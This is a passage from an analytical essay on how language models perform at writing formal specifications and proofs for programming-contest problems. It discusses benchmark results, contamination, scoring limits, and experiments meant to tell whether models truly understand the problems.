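| Remaining number | Result so far |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

The proof needs a fact that holds in every row. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the fact that continuing the specification's own definition of reversal from that row gives the expected answer, here 321. The model proved by induction that each step of the loop preserves this fact. The proof took about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean.

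An agent had three hours per theorem and could submit a proof for an official check up to 40 times. It could run Lean any number of times between checks and consult proofs that had already passed. It could not change the program or the theorem. Lean checked every finished proof, and Serbanuta and colleagues then rechecked them all in a clean copy.

The agents proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, at a total cost of $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and none needed more than seven checks.

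### Feedback and newer models

GPT-5.5's 13.82% comes from single attempts at Verus proofs, so the Lean run used a different model, proof language and amount of feedback. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also ran Claude Opus 5.5 on VeriContest's own Verus proof task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with repeated repairs on 200 problems.

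| Model and language | Problems | First attempt | With up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Verus | All 1,006 | 13.82% | – |
| GPT-5.5, Verus | 200 | 14.5% | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Verus | 50 with the longest proofs | 36% | 98% |

Feedback alone more than tripled GPT-5.5's score. The newer model did better even on its first attempt, although the problems it was given were probably harder than average. With feedback, the newer model left only one of the 50 problems unproved, so the switch to Lean was not essential.

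Memorization may partly explain the Verus result, because the benchmark's reference proofs have been public since May and Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than that. It is a less likely explanation for the Lean result, because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before that run. The model could still have reused a helpful idea from a memorized Verus proof.

Serbanuta and colleagues tested nine models on a sample of ten theorems at five levels of reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten at every level. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also received Lean's error messages but failed in all 43 attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight at the lowest level and all ten at the others, for about 50 cents each. Another small model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, proved all 50 theorems that had taken Opus the longest, even at its lowest level of effort.

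Proof is therefore no longer the bottleneck for problems like those in VeriContest, at least for a current model that can revise its work. The result is less informative about harder problems, because the benchmark includes only problems that already had a proof. The run also started from expert-reviewed specifications. Translating them into the form Rust-Prover needs was mostly automatic, and agents translated the remaining 239 specifications. Tests could confirm 658 of the translations, and the others depended on review, which found no errors. Translating a specification between formal languages is a different task from writing one from an English description.

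The published specification scores predate this generation of models. The Verus-SpecBench scores date from May, and the newest model scored on VeriContest is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. Newer models may well do much better, but the proof results don't show by how much. Lean accepts only a complete proof, so an agent writing one can check whether it has finished, whereas an agent writing a specification in Verus-SpecBench gets no signal when it leaves out a requirement.

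## What a pass rate shows about understanding

Chen and colleagues presented CodeSpecBench as a test of whether language models "truly understand the intended program behavior". A program shows only one way to reach a correct output, but a specification must state which inputs are valid and what makes an output correct. On this view, a model that understands a problem should be able to specify it. Models score far lower on specifications than on programs, so Chen and colleagues conclude that coding skill doesn't necessarily reflect a deep understanding of what the code should do.

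Agarwal and colleagues found a similar gap but interpreted it differently. gpt5.3-codex wrote working Python programs for many problems it had failed to specify, which they took as evidence that it had often understood the problem. The other paper uses the specification as the test of understanding.

Suppose a model understands a problem if it can tell valid inputs from invalid ones and correct outputs from wrong ones, whatever form the question takes. This definition leaves open what happens inside the model, but it is specific enough for both papers' claims about understanding to be right or wrong.

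### What a passing specification shows

A pass is fairly strong evidence of understanding in this sense, because the wrong outputs in Verus-SpecBench come from contestants' programs and often meet most of a problem's requirements. In the stick problem, a postcondition needs some form of the rule about the smallest P²/S to reject the rectangle of 9, 9, 15 and 15 and still accept four sticks of length 1. A model probably could not write that rule without knowing what counts as a correct answer.

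A pass rate is weaker evidence of understanding when the tests are weak. Prasetya and colleagues first checked postconditions with handwritten tests that ran every branch of the reference programs. They then added automatically generated tests, which showed that 32 (9.6%) of the Claude 3.7 postconditions that had passed were wrong.

A model can also pass by turning a known solution into a postcondition. For the watermelon problem, it could write:

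```rust
out.yes == (w % 2 == 0 && w > 2)
```

This specification is faithful, so it passes every test. But a model could have copied the formula from a published solution without working out why 2 is an exception. Changing the problem slightly would be a better test of understanding. If three friends each need a positive, even number of kilos, the answer is YES when w is even and at least 6. A model that understood the original problem should adapt the condition easily, while one that relied on memory might keep w > 2.

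This shortcut works only if each input has a single correct output, as in 489 of the 581 problems in Verus-SpecBench. The published counts make it possible to compare the two groups for gpt5.3-codex:

| Problems | Total | Specifications that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One correct output for every input | 489 | 292 (60%) |
| Several correct outputs for some inputs | 92 | 44 (48%) |

We would expect this difference if recalculating the answer helps. But the second group is small, and its problems may be harder to specify for other reasons. Many, like the stick problem, ask for the best of several possibilities.

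### Public problems and remembered solutions

Contest problems and many of their solutions are public. If a model saw them in training, its score may partly reflect memory, a problem known as contamination.

Xie and colleagues looked for signs of this in VeriContest. They split their reference specifications, programs and proofs into sequences of ten tokens, where a token is a name, a number or a punctuation mark. They searched for each sequence in the 2.7 million Rust files of The Stack, a public collection of source code.

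| Reference text | Average share of sequences found | Texts with more than 80% found |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 28.1% | 11 of 1,006 |
| Specifications | 6.1% | 0 |
| Proofs | 0.7% | 0 |

The 11 programs were all short, standard solutions that different programmers could easily write the same way, so the specifications themselves were probably not in the training data when the benchmark first appeared. But the search covered only exact matches in Rust, and The Stack dates from 2022. A model could have learned a solution from a C++ or Python program or from an explanation in English, which the search would have missed.

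Xie and colleagues also point out that GPT-5.5 does far worse on specifications than on programs, so remembered solutions can't explain the models' main difficulties. This is a good argument about the failures but a weaker one about the passes, because remembered solutions could still have helped with many of the specifications that GPT-5.5 got right.

Contamination could also raise the score on programs much more than the score on specifications, because contestants have published huge numbers of solutions but hardly anyone publishes a precondition and postcondition for a Codeforces problem. A working program would then be weaker evidence of understanding than Agarwal and colleagues assume.

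Models may remember solutions to published problems, so Prasetya and colleagues reworded or altered 40 HumanEval tasks. In one original task, the program must return a sorted list of the numbers that contain no even digit. In the new version, it receives a number k from 1 to 9 and must return the numbers that contain a digit divisible by k, with 0 always counting as divisible. Most of the 24 models wrote a correct postcondition for the new version in at least one of ten attempts, so they can't have relied entirely on remembering the old one. The study has no matching scores for the original tasks, so it can't show how much memory would have helped.

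A cleaner test would use problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. Code benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench keep adding new contest problems for this purpose. Neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues break down their specification scores by problem date. Verus-SpecBench would suit such a test well. Its problems run up to December 2025, so some may be newer than the training data of the models scored on it. Its largely automatic process can also convert later problems, and a popular contest produces many hacks within a day.

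### Working programs for problems with failed specifications

The main evidence about failure comes from gpt5.3-codex, which failed to specify 245 of the 581 problems. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the model could solve those 245 problems in Python by comparing each program's outputs with stored answers. This comparison works only if every input has one correct output. In the pairing problem 1051B, for instance, a program could print the right pairs in a different order and fail.

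This restriction left 197 problems, and Agarwal and colleagues had results for 187 of them. The model solved 153, or 81.8%.

The missing results don't affect the conclusion much. The model would have solved 62% of the 245 problems if it could solve none of the other 58, and 86% if it could solve all of them. The tests leave out very large inputs, so some of the 153 programs may be too slow for the contest, but a slow program that always gives the right answer is still evidence of understanding.

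A more serious limitation is that the figure covers only problems with a failed specification. Agarwal and colleagues don't give the success rate in Python for the 292 single-output problems that the model specified correctly. If that rate was also about 82%, the model's success at solving a problem would be unrelated to whether it had specified the problem correctly. If it was 98%, failed programs would be nine times as common among problems with a failed specification as among those with a correct one. The two skills would then be closely linked, even though the model still solved most of the problems it failed to specify.

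On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 failed to write a correct Rust program for only 25 of the 1,006 problems, but failed to write a correct specification for 431. Even if all 25 were among the 431, it solved 406 (94%) of the problems it failed to specify. It wrote correct programs for all 54 Codeforces problems rated 1400 to 1900, but correct specifications for a third of them.

### Two explanations for the gap

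One explanation is that the model can determine what counts as correct but has trouble expressing it in Verus. The other is that it can write a working program without fully determining what counts as correct.

The second explanation is plausible because a program requires less knowledge than a specification in two ways. First, a program has to produce only one correct output for each input. In 1051B, a programmer can pair each number with its neighbour without having to judge other pairings. Second, a program can assume its input is valid. The solution to the rectangle problem, 1028C, relies on the guarantee of a shared point but doesn't have to check it. A model that overlooked a limit on the input might therefore still write a correct program.

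Trouble with Verus explains some of the failures, since 54 of the 245 specifications by gpt5.3-codex did not compile. But compile errors can't account for all of them. Even if the model solved all 54 of those problems in Python, there would still be 99 others for which it wrote a working program and a specification that compiled but failed. In VeriContest, the same reasoning gives at least 94 such problems for GPT-5.5 and about 330 for Claude Opus 4.7.

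A specification that compiles can still omit information the model had. In the stick problem, gpt5.3-codex wrote a correct function for comparing rectangles but never used it. Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar omission in LeetCode problem 34, when Xie and colleagues asked it for a specification, a program and a proof together. The program was a correct binary search, which works only on a sorted list, so the model had evidently relied on the list being sorted, but its precondition didn't require this.

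Repeated runs also suggest that the failures aren't simply due to a lack of knowledge. Of the 245 tasks gpt5.3-codex failed, it solved 103 in at least one of two further runs, so it could write a passing specification for those tasks, but not reliably.

### Failures with other causes

Some failures may have little to do with either explanation. The agents in Verus-SpecBench had limited money and time, and their instructions ended with the advice to "submit whenever ready but do not wait for too long". An agent that followed this advice may have submitted a draft that it could have corrected. A faithful specification could also fail because the evaluator could not run it or it ran too slowly.

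All-or-nothing scoring hides how close a specification came to being correct. One task by Prasetya and colleagues is to multiply two numbers, divide by a third and round down. GPT-4o wrote a postcondition that passed every test but one, which it failed because of Python's limited precision with fractions. The task description didn't ask for exact arithmetic. The postcondition counts as a failure, although GPT-4o had plainly understood most of what the task required.

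Chen and colleagues also calculated the average share of cases that specifications judged correctly. The first column below is the usual all-or-nothing score.

| Model | Specifications with no errors | Cases correctly accepted | Cases correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 47.0% | 88.5% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.2% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40.5% | 94.9% | 91.8% |
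| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 25.8% | 89.3% | 87.6% |

High scores in both of the last two columns mean that the models can usually tell right answers from wrong ones. The strict score suits verification, but it is a rather harsh measure of understanding. Qwen3-32B was right on nearly nine cases in ten, but only about a quarter of its specifications had no errors.

Some tasks may also be impossible or defective, for example because the official tests contradict the problem statement. Agarwal and colleagues found that at least 86% of the problems could be solved by one or more models, so at most 81 are impossible.

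This limit matters most for the best model. Defective tasks could account for at most a third of the 245 failures by gpt5.3-codex, but up to 81 of the 129 failures by gemini-3.1pro. If all 81 were defective, gemini-3.1pro would have solved 90% of the remaining tasks instead of 77.8% of the whole set. Probably not all 81 are defective, because some may simply be hard. Tasks that a model passes may also be defective, since their tests may be too weak to expose a bad specification.

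### Does the score measure what its name suggests?

In psychological testing, construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An arithmetic test full of long, complicated sentences, for instance, may partly measure reading ability. One way to check is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the scores change.

Specification scores depend on more than whether a model understands the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55 points higher on Verus-SpecBench, where it had tools and feedback, than on VeriContest, where it had a single reply. Other conditions differ too, but the model is unlikely to understand contest problems in one benchmark and not in the other. In CodeSpecBench, GPT-5-mini failed some tasks because it wrote functions with the wrong number of arguments, which is almost no evidence about whether it understood the problem.

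The scores by topic are also hard to interpret as measures of understanding. Chen and colleagues sorted the postconditions by GPT-5-mini according to the topics of the problems:

| Topic | Postconditions that passed |
|---|---|
| Sorting | 60.8% |
| Dynamic programming | 58.2% |
| Trees | 47.9% |
| Binary search trees | 22.2% |

In a binary search tree, each element is larger than everything to its left and smaller than everything to its right. Most programmers would find this easier to understand than dynamic programming. Chen and colleagues suggest that postconditions fail more often when correctness depends on the whole structure, as it does in a tree. But a postcondition for a tree also has to traverse every branch and handle how Python stores the tree. Errors in either step could explain the low score without any misunderstanding of binary search trees.

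A measure of specification writing should capture something that ordinary coding scores miss. In VeriContest, DeepSeek V4 Pro easily beat Gemini 3 Flash at writing programs but lost to it at writing specifications. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between program and specification scores is about 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Writing specifications therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from writing programs. These scores don't show how much of that skill is understanding and how much is familiarity with the notation.

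### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The two explanations for the gap predict different results in several experiments.

| Experiment | If the model has trouble expressing what it knows | If its account of the problem is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Write the conditions in Python instead of Verus | The score rises close to the score on programs | The score stays well below it |
| Judge single inputs and outputs | The model corrects the mistakes in its specification | The model repeats them |
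| Describe the conditions in English | The description includes what the specification left out | The description has the same gaps |

CodeSpecBench comes closest to the Python experiment. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 71.2% of the LeetCode problems but wrote correct specifications for only 13.1%. Qwen3-8B solved 59.4% and wrote correct specifications for 4.2%. Both models write Python well, so an unfamiliar language can't be the main reason for their low specification scores.

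Chen and colleagues tested specifications much more strictly than programs. A program had to give the right output for about 50 valid inputs, while a specification had to give the right verdict on an average of 218 cases, including 50 invalid inputs, which a program never has to handle. Scoring the postcondition separately would give a fairer comparison. GPT-5-mini's postconditions passed for about 60% of problems in many topics, compared with 47% for its complete specifications, so the invalid inputs explain part of the gap between programs and specifications, but probably not most of it. For the second part of CodeSpecBench, which uses whole software projects, Chen and colleagues took the program scores from the developers' own reports, so the large gap there may partly reflect different test conditions.

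These results come from older models. Nobody has published the most useful version of the experiment, which would test whether gpt5.3-codex can write Python conditions for the 245 problems that it failed to specify in Verus. Researchers could keep the same tests, because Agarwal and colleagues' printers can turn the typed values back into text.

Xie and colleagues tested the opposite skill, reading a specification. They gave models the reference specification without the problem statement and asked for a program.

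| Model | Program from the statement | Program from the specification | Specification from the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51% | 77.44% | 57.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.84% | 82.01% | 17.30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14% | 80.62% | 22.56% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.50% | 43.94% | 0.40% |

All four models read Verus specifications much better than they write them. Qwen 3.6 produced correct programs from 442 specifications but wrote only four correct specifications itself. The reading scores may be too low, because models often copied types such as `int` from the specification into the program, where Rust doesn't allow them. But some models may have recognised problems from function names, such as `search_range` for LeetCode problem 34. With that reservation, the results suggest that much of the models' difficulty is in writing the notation.

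The experiment with single inputs and outputs would be simple to run, because Verus-SpecBench already has labelled cases. In 1051B, gpt5.3-codex wrote a postcondition that accepts the pairs (3, 6) and (4, 5). A researcher could show the model this output and ask whether it is correct. If the model answers that 3 and 6 share a factor, it knew the rule but failed to put it into the specification. The questions would also need to include correct outputs, since a model that always answered "wrong" would otherwise get a perfect score. With ten cases per problem, a model that guessed would get all of them right in only about one problem in a thousand.

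In the closest existing experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had gpt5.3-codex judge its own specifications. It rejected 74% of those that compiled but failed the tests and only 8% of those that passed. The model could therefore often detect that something was wrong with its own work, which suggests that it hadn't simply misunderstood the problem. But it only had to accept or reject each specification, so it may sometimes have rejected a faulty one for the wrong reason. Asking for a counterexample would help to rule this out. The evaluator could run the specification on the counterexample and use the contest's validator and checker to confirm that the specification's verdict is wrong.

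Prasetya and colleagues already ran most of the experiment with English descriptions, since they prompted the model to extract the postcondition in English and then write it as a Python function. But they also told the model not to explain, and they scored only the function. If experts scored the English version too, they could see at which step each missing requirement was lost. For 1028C, if the description included the promise about the shared point and the precondition didn't, the model dropped it while translating the description into the precondition.

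Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that even faulty specifications contain useful knowledge. They had a model write ten programs for each problem, along with a specification and five test inputs. They discarded inputs that violated the model's own precondition, ran the programs on the rest, and ranked them by how often their outputs satisfied the model's postcondition.

| Model | Correct program, random choice | Correct program, top-ranked choice |
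|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 73.9% |

Ranking programs by the specifications raised Qwen3-32B's score by only 2.7 points. A perfect ranking would have raised it by at least 13, because five randomly chosen programs included at least one correct one for 84.1% of the problems. Most of the specifications used in the ranking were wrong, but the ranking still improved the choice. Running the programs on the same five inputs and choosing the most common outputs might have worked just as well. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the specifications.
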